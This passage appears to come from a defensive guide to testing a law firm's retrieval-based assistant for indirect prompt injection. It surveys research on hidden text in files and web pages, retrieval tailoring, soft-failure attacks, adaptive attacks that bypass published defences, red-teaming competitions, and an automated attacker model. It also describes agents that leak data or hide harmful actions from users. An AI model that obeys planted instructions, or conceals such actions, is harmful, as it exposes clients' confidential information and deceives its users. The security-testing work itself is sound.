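Testing the live assistant could cause the kind of breach the test is meant to prevent. If a planted instruction works, the assistant sends a real settlement figure to the tester's server. A lawyer whose question retrieves the planted text during the test might also get a manipulated answer about a real case. NIST advises organisations to consider using a separate system with fake personal data if a test could expose the real data to people not authorised to see it.

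The firm should not copy the live index, because it holds the text of every passage. It can build a new one by putting invented documents through the same parser, splitter, embedding model and reranker, with the same settings and permission labels. The size of the test corpus also matters, because a planted letter that comes up in every search of a small corpus might rarely come up in the real one. If each document is a single passage and the search returns ten, it returns 2% of a 500-document test corpus but only 0.005% of the firm's real corpus of 200,000. The firm can enlarge the test corpus with published judgments and computer-generated correspondence.

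**Synthetic documents.** The invented memos and letters should match the real ones in file type, layout and length. Suppose the firm's real memos are twelve pages long, with the confidentiality notice on page one and the lowest offer on page nine. The splitter will put the notice and the offer in different passages. If the synthetic memo is one paragraph long, they will stay together, and a filter that looks for the notice will catch a leak in the test that it would miss in practice.

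A **canary string** is a unique, harmless marker that the tester puts in a document to make a leak easy to detect. Eight random letters and digits allow about 2.8 trillion combinations (36^8), so a match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. If every restricted document has a different string, the tester can also tell which document leaked. AISI Japan uses the similar term "canary token" for a different marker, one in the model's output that helps a safeguard distinguish normal behaviour from abnormal.

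A search for a canary string can miss a leak, because the assistant may summarise a memo accurately but leave out the meaningless code. The tester should therefore include invented facts as well. For example, the memo might give the client's lowest offer as £417,350, a sum that appears nowhere else in the corpus. A search for that sum will still miss "a little over £400,000", so somebody has to read some of the answers. IMDA suggests simple text matching for exact patterns, a language model as judge for indirect disclosures, and human reviewers where the stakes are high or the subject is specialised. All three methods probably apply to a law firm.

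IMDA also warns that canary phrases can affect how an application performs or behaves, and advises using them sparingly. Putting one in every passage would catch more leaks but make the test documents look less like real ones.

**Test accounts.** The tester needs an account for each role in the table, with exactly that role's permissions. A developer's account that can read everything would make the tests of statements 1 and 2 meaningless. The copy must also enforce permissions as the live system does. One of the seven risk scenarios in AISI Japan's worked example is that users can read documents they have no right to see, because access to the model does not match access to the documents. The worksheet defers that scenario on the grounds that the environment did not manage access rights. That may have made sense for the exercise, but at the law firm it would remove one of the main reasons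 for testing.

IMDA proposes marking a few records "confidential" and checking whether the application will quote from them. This is worth doing, but a model might not quote marked records even if the search doesn't enforce database permissions. The test corpus should therefore also include restricted memos with no such marking. A later section covers the entitlement check.

**Outbound traffic.** The tester should own the web server and mailbox that receive any leaked data, and should record each request in full. The copy should stay connected to the internet, because otherwise a leak that would have worked may look like a harmless error. Some requests may come from the AI provider's servers, as in ShadowLeak, so the receiving server has to be reachable from outside. The copy also needs the live system's list of approved sites, or the test could miss a hole like the one EchoLeak used.

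### What the copy can't show

NIST observes that testers can miss flaws because test systems usually differ from live ones. In a RAG system, the largest difference is probably in the documents.

Real files are messier than anything a tester is likely to invent. They include crooked scans, long chains of forwarded emails, and the same advice saved under three file names. A parser may handle invented files perfectly but lose the sender's name from a real email chain. A confidential fact may also be repeated in places nobody thought to restrict, such as a calendar entry or an invoice.

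Permissions are a bigger problem because the tester gives every synthetic document the correct label. The copy can therefore show whether the assistant obeys the labels, but not whether the labels on the real documents are right. In one of AISI Japan's scenarios, an administrator uploads a file that users shouldn't see. AISI Japan rates the feasibility as high because an ordinary mistake is enough. A collection of 200,000 documents probably contains some mistakes of this kind already.

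The firm can recover part of what it loses by testing on a copy. A program can compare the permission labels in the live index with the case-management records without anyone reading a document. The firm can also run a few tests on the live assistant, using an invented case that only the test accounts can open. The planted text should be written to extract only that case's canary strings, and the receiving addresses should belong to the tester. If an attack behaves the same way on the live assistant and the copy, the results from the copy are more believable. If it doesn't, the copy is wrong in some respect, and the firm should find out how before relying on the other results.

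The live tests carry some risk, since a planted instruction might expose something the tester didn't intend to reveal. AISI Japan also warns that testing a live system can slow it down and interfere with its monitoring. A handful of live tests seems a fair compromise, provided the firm has run the same cases on the copy first.

### Written permission

Getting past an access control without permission is a crime in many countries, even if the tester means well. A tester should therefore have written authorisation before planting anything. Security testers call this document the rules of engagement. NIST (2008) defines it as the detailed guidelines and constraints that the parties agree before a test, and provides a template in SP 800-115.

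For the example assistant, the document should name the testers, the dates, the systems, the accounts and the receiving addresses. It should list what the testers may plant and where, and forbid them from targeting real client papers or emailing anyone outside the test. The person who signs needs authority over the documents as well as the software, so an IT manager's signature may not be enough. The firm may also need to check the model provider's terms, which can limit the number of requests or prohibit certain tests.

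If the testers come from outside, AISI Japan recommends a contract that covers confidentiality, security measures, a ban on subcontracting and, where necessary, audits. It also recommends agreeing in advance on when to stop the exercise, whom to call if something breaks, and how to report an urgent flaw before the final report. I would also have the firm stop the test and treat the event as a possible breach if a tester sees any real client document.

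The permission should also cover monitoring. AISI Japan suggests asking for temporary changes to alarms that the test would set off. If these changes switch off a safeguard that normally blocks attacks, the results no longer describe the system that lawyers use. It is usually better to leave the safeguards on and warn the people who receive the alerts. They also need a way to tell the tester's activity from a real attack, which could arrive during the same week, such as a list of planted documents and test accounts.

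### Clean-up and logs

AISI Japan tells the team to suspend or delete the temporary accounts and restore any relaxed defences once the attacks are over. A RAG test also leaves planted documents behind, and an instruction forgotten in the live corpus could affect a real user months later.

Deleting the original file of a planted document may leave its passages and embeddings in the index, a copy in a cache and, as in the CoSnitch attack, an instruction in the assistant's memory. The tester should keep a register of every planted document from the start, with its location and its canary string. After removing everything, the tester can search each store for those strings and repeat the questions that used to retrieve the documents.

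The firm may want to keep the test copy, because AISI Japan recommends using the records to repeat successful attacks after a repair. Keeping it is easier if it contains only synthetic text. The copy should stay off the network between tests, and nobody should connect it to the live corpus for convenience.

The logs need more protection than people may expect. To explain a failure, the tester needs a record of the question, the retrieved passages, the full context, the answer and any outgoing request. On a live system, these records could together contain papers from many cases, including combinations that no single lawyer is allowed to see. Anyone who can search the logs can then bypass the entitlement checks without attacking the assistant.

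The tester can record everything on the synthetic copy, but on the live system it is safer to keep full records only for the test accounts and store only document numbers and canary matches for other accounts. If real text gets into a log, the log should have the same restrictions as the most sensitive document in it, and a date for deletion. The firm should ask the model's provider and any outside testers what copies they hold, since deleting its own log will not delete theirs. AISI Japan also advises strict control over the finished report, because an attacker could use its account of which attacks worked.

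## Testing each step from ingestion to output

When an attack on the synthetic copy fails, the tester can use the logs to find the step that stopped it. The parser may have dropped the planted text, the search may have ranked it too low, the model may have ignored it, or the model may have followed it but had no way to send the data out. The firm needs to know which, because an opposing solicitor can overcome a low search ranking by writing a more relevant letter, but can't make an assistant send an email if it has no email tool.

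### Four steps and their product

A planted instruction has to get through four steps to do harm. It must survive parsing, an ordinary question must retrieve it, the model must obey it, and the result must have a harmful effect. The probability that all four happen is

P(harm) = P(parsed) × P(retrieved | parsed) × P(obeyed | retrieved) × P(effect | obeyed),

where the vertical bar means "given that". Each factor after the first counts only the cases that got through the step before. For the settlement-memo attack on the example assistant, the invented rates might be as follows.

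| Step | What the tester records | Invented rate |
|---|---|---|
| The text survives parsing | Whether it is in the index, in which passages, and with what sender and restrictions attached | 0.9 |
| An ordinary question retrieves it | The search the system actually ran, the letter's rank before and after reranking, and whether it reached the context | 0.2 |
| The model obeys it | The full answer and every attempted tool call, including any that a safeguard blocked | 0.05 |
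| The result does harm | What arrived at the tester's server or mailbox, what the draft email contained, and how the answer changed | 0.5 |

The last rate is a half because the memo is not always in the context with the letter, and the interface sometimes strips out the link. Multiplying the four rates gives 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0045, or 0.45%. In 1,000 tests, about 900 letters would reach the index and 180 would reach the model. The model would follow the instructions in 9 of them, and 4 or 5 of those would leak the memo.

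If the attacker can make retrieval certain, the product rises from 0.45% to 0.9 × 1 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.25%. The risk is five times as high, although the firm has changed nothing and its original test was accurate. Raising the parsing rate from 0.9 to 1 instead would help the attacker much less, since the total would only reach 0.5%.

Unlike the others, the last factor depends mostly on the firm, which can close exit routes whatever the attacker writes. A test report should therefore give the rate for each step as well as the total. All these rates are per question. A later section covers repeated attempts and how precisely a test can measure such small rates.

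### What the parser passes on

Text extractors differ in what they return from the same document. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, put a different marker in many of the places where a Word, Excel or PowerPoint file can hold text, then ran the files through ten widely used extractors and searched the output. In 19 of these places, at least one extractor returned text that a person opening the file would not see. In another 12, at least one extractor dropped text that the person would see. The law firm can run the same check with canary strings, without a language model.

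Two of the six extractors that Li tested on Word files lost headers, footers and footnotes. With either of them, a confidentiality notice in a memo's header would never reach a filter that looks for it.

Hidden text is common in harmless files. Li found it in 7% of 1,000 real Word documents, and speaker notes in 71% of 312 presentations. So a tester can't assume that hidden text in the live corpus is evidence of an attack, and the firm can't reject every file that contains it.

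*What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) catalogues 25 ways the text extracted from a PDF can differ from the page on the screen. Liu and Ming tested seven commercial AI services, and each was vulnerable to between 12 and 21 of these differences. The route a file took into the service mattered more than the choice of model. GPT-5.4, for example, was vulnerable to 21 through OpenAI's interface but 17 through Microsoft's Azure.

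The length of the PDF also mattered. None of the 25 worked against Google's Gemini web chat when the PDF had 1, 40 or 80 pages, but 21 worked when it had 120. Liu and Ming suggest that the service reads short files as images, as a person would, and switches to extracted text for long ones, possibly to save money. A law firm that tested only with two-page letters could miss a weakness that appears only in its court bundles.

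Web pages give an attacker more places to put text. Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, built a benchmark called OpenRAG-Soc from 6,200 pages in the style of social media. They placed instructions in five parts of a page that often survive ingestion, and measured how often the model followed them. The model had developer instructions not to obey anything in the retrieved text. The table gives the attack success rate with no cleaning, with each of two kinds of cleaning alone, and with both kinds plus a rule that the model must cite a passage for every sentence.

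| Where the instruction was | No cleaning | Hidden markup removed | Characters normalised | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text marked as hidden | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Text positioned off the screen | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Image descriptions | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| Characters with no width | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Labels for screen readers | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
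| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

Each kind of cleaning works on the formats it was designed for and does almost nothing for the others, so a firm that tested only one format could easily misjudge its cleaner. With both kinds switched on, the share of questions the system answered fell by only about two percentage points.

These rates are measured from the model's answers, so they combine the effects of several steps. Screen-reader labels look like the safest format at 9.6%, but that could be because the parser usually dropped the label or because the model usually ignored it. A tester can find out which by putting a canary string in the label and searching the index for it.

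Cleaning is also limited because a law firm can strip hidden text from an opposing solicitor's letter but has to keep the visible text. Of the attacks that still worked after Guo and Wei applied their defences, 49% used instructions in ordinary visible text.

The tester should store the original file alongside the extracted text. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) points out that converting a PDF to plain text can destroy the evidence that an instruction was hidden. Someone who later reads only the index would see an odd sentence but couldn't tell that it had been hidden from the lawyer.

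### Whether an ordinary question finds the text

Many studies of indirect injection have skipped the search and assumed that the hostile text was already in the context. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, tested that assumption on 11 public corpora, the largest with 8.8 million documents. For each of 100 questions per corpus, they planted one item and checked whether the search returned it in the top five results.

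The search never returned a planted instruction that wasn't tailored to the question, but on most of the corpora it returned tailored text almost every time. Two corpora were harder, but even there the best rates were typically above 80%. On a corpus of financial questions, the search also returned tailored text nearly every time with all eight embedding models tested, including commercial ones.

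The attacker needed access to the embedding model but never saw the corpus, and the attack cost as little as $0.21 per question. In the law firm's example, this is the increase from 0.2 to almost 1.

The other result, zero, would be a poor estimate for the firm. Chang and colleagues' unmodified text was a general command unrelated to the question, while the other side's letters match the lawyers' questions without tailoring.

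*Rag 'n Roll* (De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino, 2024) was one of the first tests of complete RAG systems. It used 119 questions and about 3,000 documents, and planted false documents on the subject of each question. With one plain false document per question, the system gave the attacker's answer 19.3% of the time, and both the true and the false answer another 18.5% of the time.

De Stefano and colleagues found that documents optimised to rank higher did better than plain ones, but most attacks levelled off at a success rate of around 40%, or up to 60% if an answer containing both the true and the false version counts as a success. Two plain documents did about as well as one optimised document. These figures are mainly of historical interest because they are for false facts and older models, but they show that relevant text can be retrieved without any special technique.

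Chang and colleagues also found that the size of the corpus had no visible effect on their attack. The attack was harder when the corpus already held several documents that closely matched the question, since the planted text had to outrank them. Adding thousands of published judgments to the test copy will therefore make it larger without making the search much more realistic. The invented case also needs a large file of its own, with several memos and letters on the same points, as a real case would have.

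In Chang and colleagues' tests, text tailored to one embedding model often did poorly with another, and in one pairing the search returned it only 10% of the time. An attacker who doesn't know which model the firm uses would therefore have to guess, but the firm shouldn't rely on this for long, because its supplier may name the model in public documents. The tests did not include rerankers or searches that combine embeddings with keywords.

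Chang and colleagues reported at the USENIX Security conference that a single planted email made a system of several cooperating AI agents send out the user's login keys in 80% of trials. The system used GPT-4o, a now-old model that OpenAI released in 2024, so the 80% is poor evidence of how a current model would behave. The retrieval results don't depend on GPT-4o and are the better reason to take the study seriously.

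### Splitting, reranking and long contexts

Splitting a document into passages can separate a planted instruction from the relevant text that would have got it retrieved. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures this by dividing the best passage's match with the question by the whole document's match. A score near 1 means splitting barely reduced the match. With the smallest passages, documents from three existing attacks had median scores of about 0.3, while documents written to withstand splitting scored 0.81.

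Guo and Wei found that changing the passage size made little difference to their attacks, perhaps because a short instruction fits inside one passage whatever its size. Small passages are therefore weak protection against an attacker who expects them. The tester should plant text at more than one point in the letters and record which passage each piece ends up in.

The evidence on reranking looks contradictory. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) reports that an ordinary reranker, trained only on harmless data, made existing attacks largely ineffective, and then presents a stronger attack designed to get past it. Nie and colleagues found much the same. But *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven attacks on a product-recommendation system and found that reranking raised their success rate by an average of 16.5 percentage points. Passing only the top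 five results to the model then lowered it by 4.6 points.

The type of reranker probably explains most of this. Yin and colleagues used a general language model to rank the products, and a language model that reads a planted instruction may follow it. The rerankers in the other two studies only score how well a passage fits a question. A law firm that upgrades to a language-model reranker may get better search results but also give an attacker a second model to manipulate, so it should rerun the retrieval tests after any such change.

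There is no clear rule for how many passages to put in the context. De Stefano and colleagues found that retrieving more passages tended to help against false facts, because some of the extra passages contained the true answer. Guo and Wei found that going from three passages to ten slightly increased the success of instructions hidden in web pages. The results may differ because extra passages can contradict a false fact, while an instruction may only need to be in the context to work.

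Retrieving more passages also puts the settlement memo and the planted letter in the context together more often. A firm that doubles the number of passages to improve its answers could raise both the second and fourth rates in the example.

### Why the firm needs both kinds of test

In an in-context test, the tester puts the planted text straight into the context, whereas in an end-to-end test the planted document has to get there through ingestion and retrieval. Either test can give a figure that is too high or too low.

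An in-context test can make an attack look far more dangerous than it is. Yin and colleagues ran their seven attacks both in context and end to end. From the position they tested most closely, about a fifth of the attacked documents no longer reached the reranker when they had to pass through a real search. Some attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time end to end. The planted text had made the documents worse matches for the question, which an in-context test can't detect because it skips the search.

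Putting the attack directly in the context can also make it look less dangerous. In one of Chang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o-mini ran the attacker's code in 4% of trials when they put the bare instruction in the context, and in up to 26% when the search retrieved tailored text. In a test with several agents, the same model's rate fell from 54% to 42% or less. The tailored text differed from the bare instruction, so retrieval alone may not account for these changes, but testers still can't safely treat an in-context result as the upper limit on an attack's success rate.

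Combining figures from the two kinds of test can cause a subtler error. Suppose 200 planted letters have reached the law firm's index. Half are ordinary letters containing a mild request, and half are blunt commands that barely mention the case.

- **End to end:** The search returns 35 of the ordinary letters, and the model obeys none of them. It returns only 5 of the blunt letters, and the model obeys 2. Retrieval is therefore 40 out of 200, or 20%, and obedience is 2 out of 40, or 5%, as in the earlier example.
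- **In context:** The tester puts all 200 letters straight into the context. The model obeys none of the ordinary letters and 40 of the blunt ones, so obedience is 40 out of 200, or 20%.

Only 2 of the 200 letters, or 1%, were both retrieved and obeyed. Multiplying the 20% retrieval rate by the 20% obedience rate gives 4%, which is too high because the search returned mostly harmless letters. The correct calculation uses the obedience rate among retrieved letters, which was 2 in 40, or 5%.

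The 2.25% estimate could be much too low for a determined attacker, because it depends on obedience staying at 5% when retrieval becomes certain. If the attacker finds a way to get the blunt letters retrieved every time, obedience rises to 40%, and the product becomes 0.9 × 1 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 18%.

This is a realistic worry. The bluntest of Yin and colleagues' seven attacks rose furthest up the ranking when they guaranteed that the search would return it, and lost the most when they didn't. Chang and colleagues' tailoring removes the obstacle of getting the search to return the attack.

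An end-to-end test alone would have shown the firm a rate of 0.45% and given little warning of 18%. It also produces very little evidence about the model. At the rates in the first example, only 180 planted letters would reach the model in 1,000 end-to-end tests, compared with all 1,000 in the same number of in-context tests. A result of zero can also have a mundane cause, such as an indexing job that never ran. Before accepting a zero, the tester should search for the planted letter by its canary string and confirm that the system can find it.

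It is probably best to run the end-to-end tests first and save the context from each one. Where the search missed the planted letter, the tester can replace the last passage in the saved context with the planted one and run the model again. This keeps the other retrieved passages, including any confidential memo, which an invented context might lack. The firm can then report both the attack success rate it measured end to end and the rate if the attacker could always get the planted passage retrieved.

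The tester should also save the search query. Chang and colleagues saw AI agents rewrite the user's question before searching, sometimes heavily, so a planted letter that matches the lawyer's words may not match the query the system used.

### Harm without a leak

So far, the only harm considered in the example has been a leaked memo. Planted text can also make the assistant's answers worse without sending anything to the tester's server.

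Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, planted documents that made RAG systems give fluent answers with almost no useful content, which they call a soft failure. Across three sets of questions and three models, the attack succeeded in more than 79% of cases, and outright refusals stayed below 15%. Retrieving up to ten passages did not help. Standard checks for refusals and unsafe answers found essentially nothing wrong. The main models, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, are old, so the rates may not apply to a current assistant, but such an attack is hard to notice whatever the model's age.

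If a lawyer at the law firm asked when the defence was due, the assistant would normally give the date and cite the court's order. After the attack, it might reply that the papers appear to differ and that she should confirm the date. This sounds like sensible caution, and she would probably blame the filing before she suspected the other side. If it happened on every question about the case, the assistant would be no use to her there, and she might never report the problem.

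Soft failures don't quite fit the four steps, because the planted document may contain no instruction to obey. It can instead invent a conflict between sources. The third step then tests whether the model relied on the document. The same applies to Li's misleading Office files, none of which contained an instruction. Li gave them to eight AI assistants and coding agents in October 2026, and at least one file misled each of them. In one file, a slide that displayed "Contractor indemnifies Client" could reach the model with the two parties swapped. A test that checked only whether the model obeyed a command would have passed an assistant that told a lawyer the wrong party bore the loss.

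To catch this kind of harm, the tester has to judge the quality of the answers. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to score whether each answer solved the problem, gave specific facts and contained new information. A law firm could use a similar score to sort the answers, then have a lawyer read the doubtful ones. The firm can also prepare correct answers in advance for questions about dates, sums and parties.

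The score means little without a baseline, because RAG systems also fail when nobody attacks them. De Stefano and colleagues' system failed to answer about a quarter of its questions correctly before they had planted anything. The tester should ask each question twice, once with the planted document in the corpus and once without it, and give both answers to a reader who doesn't know which is which. Suppose the assistant gives a useful answer to 90 of 100 questions without the document and 70 with it. The second run has 30 poor answers, but the first had 10, so the net loss is 20 useful answers. The firm should report this loss separately from the leak rate, because removing links and email would not reduce the loss.

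## Choosing attack cases: fixed sets, tailored attacks and human testers

The law firm's threat model gives 204 cases in which an outsider plants text. Each case specifies the people involved, the entry point and the exit route, but someone still has to write the text, and the test result depends heavily on how good it is. The tester can copy attacks from a published list, use a program to revise them based on the assistant's responses, or ask skilled people to attack the assistant. In one experiment described below, changing only the attacks raised the success rate against the same model from 11% to 81%.

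Most of the evidence comes from studies of agents, systems in which a model uses tools for tasks such as booking travel or editing code. The example assistant mainly answers questions, and its only tool drafts emails. Planted text can steer both kinds of system, but an agent usually has more tools to misuse, and most of these studies are in-context tests. The firm can use them to learn which testing methods find more weaknesses, but shouldn't use their success rates to estimate how often attacks would succeed against its own assistant.

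### What a fixed test set is good for

A fixed test set is a list of attack cases that someone writes in advance and runs unchanged against every system. If the example assistant leaks a canary string in 2 of 100 cases before an update and in 15 afterwards, the update is the likely cause, because the attacks stayed the same. Software engineers call this before-and-after comparison a regression check. The firm can also compare two suppliers' models by running the same list on both.

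Yi, Xie and colleagues published BIPIA, an early and influential test set, in 2023. It places instructions inside emails, web pages, tables, news articles and answers about code, then asks a model to answer a question about the material or summarise it. The model has no tools and receives the material directly. This is quite close to what the law firm's assistant does, except that the assistant first searches for its material.

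AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich released in 2024, tests agents in four simulated settings: an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging service Slack and a bank. Each case pairs an ordinary task from the user with a malicious one from the attacker, and hides the attacker's instruction in data that the agent reads. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes how staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within NIST, spent several days fixing bugs in AgentDojo's cases and adding three attack goals that it lacked, including the bulk theft of a user's files.

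Abdulhamid, Abuelsorour and colleagues (2026), in *Beam Model Technical Report*, ran 11 models through a fixed set of 949 cases adapted from AgentDojo. They used the same attack template throughout and tested the models with and without a short policy telling the model to ignore instructions in what it reads. For Inkling 1T, the policy cut the attack success rate from 43.4% to 1.1%. They also measured how many ordinary tasks each model completed. Nemotron 3 Ultra had an attack success rate of only 1.2% because it often failed to complete tasks, whether the user's or the attacker's. It finished just 61% of its ordinary tasks when nobody was attacking it.

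### Why the scores age

Published attacks worked on the models of their day, but developers learn to block them, often by training new models on similar examples, and the attack success rate falls towards zero. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that fixed attacks on simple agents had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. A near-zero attack success rate on AgentDojo today can't show whether a model resists planted instructions in general or only the ones its developers have seen.

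A newer set solves this for a while. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,876 attack tasks across 14 fields, set in simulated copies of services such as Gmail and PayPal. Attacks by third parties succeeded 25.2% to 55.7% of the time, depending on the agent software. Attacks hidden in an agent's tools or add-on skills succeeded more often than those in its surroundings, such as emails and web pages, so the overall rates may be too high for a document assistant that nobody can extend with new tools. But email and calendar services were among the most vulnerable settings, and the law firm's corpus contains a lot of email.

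Chen and colleagues developed their attacks against a stand-in agent and then froze them, so this set will age too.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* adapts a benchmark of professional work, with tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, and adds attacks modelled on those the company's researchers have found in real products. PromptArmor made five attempts at each case. Attack success rates ran from 2.4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 91.4% for xAI's Grok 4.5. PromptArmor sells protection against these attacks and has a reason to publish alarming figures, but that motive doesn't easily explain the spread between models. Abdulhamid and colleagues, who built the Beam model, measured a success rate of 3.1% on their AgentDojo cases, while PromptArmor measured 72.9%, so a buyer who had seen only the first figure would have been badly misled. The tasks and the surrounding software differed as well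 as the attacks, so the ageing of the AgentDojo attacks can't account for the whole gap.

### Tailoring attacks and testing them on new tasks

An adaptive attacker revises the attack based on how the target system behaves. In January 2025, CAISI tested what this adds by attacking an agent running on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had released that model in October 2024, and at the time of the test it was among the models that best resisted AgentDojo's attacks.

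CAISI staff and testers from the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on a random sample of user tasks from AgentDojo's office workspace, then tried those attacks on other tasks they had set aside from the same workspace. The strongest new attack had a success rate of 81%, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack.

The tasks they set aside are called held-out tasks, and they make the result convincing because they show whether an attack works beyond the tasks used to develop it. Suppose the law firm's tester rewrites a planted letter until it works when a lawyer asks "When is the defence due?" The letter may depend on some detail of that question. A real opposing solicitor doesn't choose what the lawyer asks, so the tester needs to know whether the letter works with other questions. If it succeeds with 18 of the 20 questions used to develop it and with 3 of 20 new ones,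 the fair estimate of its success rate is 3 in 20, or 15%. The tester should also pick the best letter before looking at the new questions, because picking it afterwards would make the result look better than it is.

CAISI's new attacks also worked in the other three AgentDojo settings, which the testers had not used when developing the attacks. An attacker may therefore not need to know much about the target system. An opposing solicitor, for example, could develop attacks on another firm's assistant or on one they had built themselves.

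Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now more than two years old, and the 81% doesn't measure how current models perform. But a system can still score well on old attacks and badly on attacks written for it.

CAISI also compared five malicious goals and found that attack success rates varied widely around an average of 57%. The law firm should report each goal separately, because an average could hide a high rate for the leak that matters most.

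### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to 12 published defences. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The table lists the defences with the clearest original figures.

| Defence | Earlier result | Result under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, which change how the prompt presents the user's task and outside text | As low as 1% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks | Above 95% for both |
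| MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection | 2% on AgentDojo | 96% |
| Data Sentinel, which tests incoming text with a hidden task | Almost no missed attacks | Bypassed in every case |

StruQ, another defence that relies on training, failed every time. Three filters that look for hostile text (Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard and Model Armor) let through more than 90% of attacks, and a fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%. MELON, which runs the model twice and compares what it does, failed 76% of the time, or 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked. Adaptive attacks beat the remaining two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, at least 96% of the time, but these matter less here because they are meant to stop users from extracting dangerous information.

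Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could fail, and deliberately set no tight limit on the attacker's computing power. The programs that attacked the filters also received the filter's confidence score for each attempt. An opposing solicitor would have neither advantage, so these figures come from a much stronger attacker than the firm is likely to face.

Adaptive attacks are still relevant to a system that mostly answers questions. Nasr and colleagues tested StruQ and DataSentinel on plain text tasks that involved no tools, such as deciding whether a message was spam. Adaptive attacks beat these defences as thoroughly as they beat the defences for agents.

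The study also included an online competition with more than 500 human participants. On a selection of scenarios, they collectively found a working attack every time, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison is uneven because it sets several hundred people against one program, but the people found weaknesses that the program missed.

### What hundreds of human testers found

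Gray Swan, a company that runs competitions in attacking AI models, held a large public one on indirect injection in late 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

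In most of the scenarios behind those rates, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, almost twice its headline rate. A law firm would want to count a leak whether or not the assistant mentioned it. The rates also include every failed attempt participants made while looking for an attack that worked. Participants succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in only one in every 200 attempts, but they found at least one working attack in 13 of 37 scenarios.

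The conditions favoured the attackers, who could read the conversation so far, knew the exact action they had to cause, and could be sure the model would read their text. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. The law firm's opponents would have to guess the question and get the search to return their letter. Of the three kinds of agent in the competition, those that use tools to read messages and records are the closest to the example assistant. They were also the most vulnerable, with attacks succeeding 4.8% of the time, compared with 2.5% for coding agents.

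A few skilled people had a large influence on the results. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of attack that worked against several models with only small changes of wording. Four people wrote all the attacks in four of those families. The largest family worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. This suggests that a firm would do better to hire two very good testers than twenty beginners. Willison (2026) similarly points out that the failure of 6,000 attempts to attack an AI assistant in a public challenge doesn't guarantee that someone with a more sophisticated approach would fail too.

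#### Attacks that carry over in one direction

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 successful attacks against every model. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, written by staff who helped with the analysis, highlights the same pattern. Forty-four attacks is a small sample, but the pattern held across most of the 13 models.

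The value of a fixed test set depends on which models its attacks have worked against. If the law firm's assistant runs on a strong model, a list of attacks that worked on weak ones will probably give a score near zero and reveal very little. For the same reason, a tester who develops attacks on a cheap model to save money may find that they fail against the model the assistant uses.

#### The later rounds

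Gray Swan held further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, according to Abdulhamid and colleagues. On 1 December, Gray Swan's *Latest News* page listed no report on any of them. The best available indication comes from Kurakin and colleagues, who say that attacks carried over from the competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

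That is a real improvement, but replaying old competition entries is still a fixed test and has the weakness of all fixed tests. Kurakin and colleagues then showed that a new attacker could still beat the same kind of model.

### Automated attackers

In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a model it had trained to attack other models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the model tries an attack, observes the response and revises the attack, much as a human tester would. In a replica of Gray Swan's competition, it found working attacks against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

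The comparison probably overstates GPT-Red's advantage over the human testers, because GPT-5.1 joined the competition only for the second of the two main waves and people made fewer attempts against it than against the other models. Still, the gap is very large. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) also reports that an ordinary model, GPT-5.5, roughly matched the human testers when it had one try at each attack and beat them when it could experiment on its target. This result is useful for the law firm because OpenAI does not make GPT-Red available to others.

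GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that was running a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it made the live agent cut the price of an expensive item, order a new one to sell at 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. So attacks developed on a copy can work on the original, which gives some support to the law firm's plan to do most of its testing on a synthetic copy.

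GPT-Red's training left gaps, though. It controlled one tool result or a few files, placed where the target would read them, so it never had to get a document retrieved by a search. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that it had less training in attacks that use images or unfold over several turns. Both kinds of attack are relevant to a law firm, which receives scanned letters and can receive dozens of them over a year in a single dispute.

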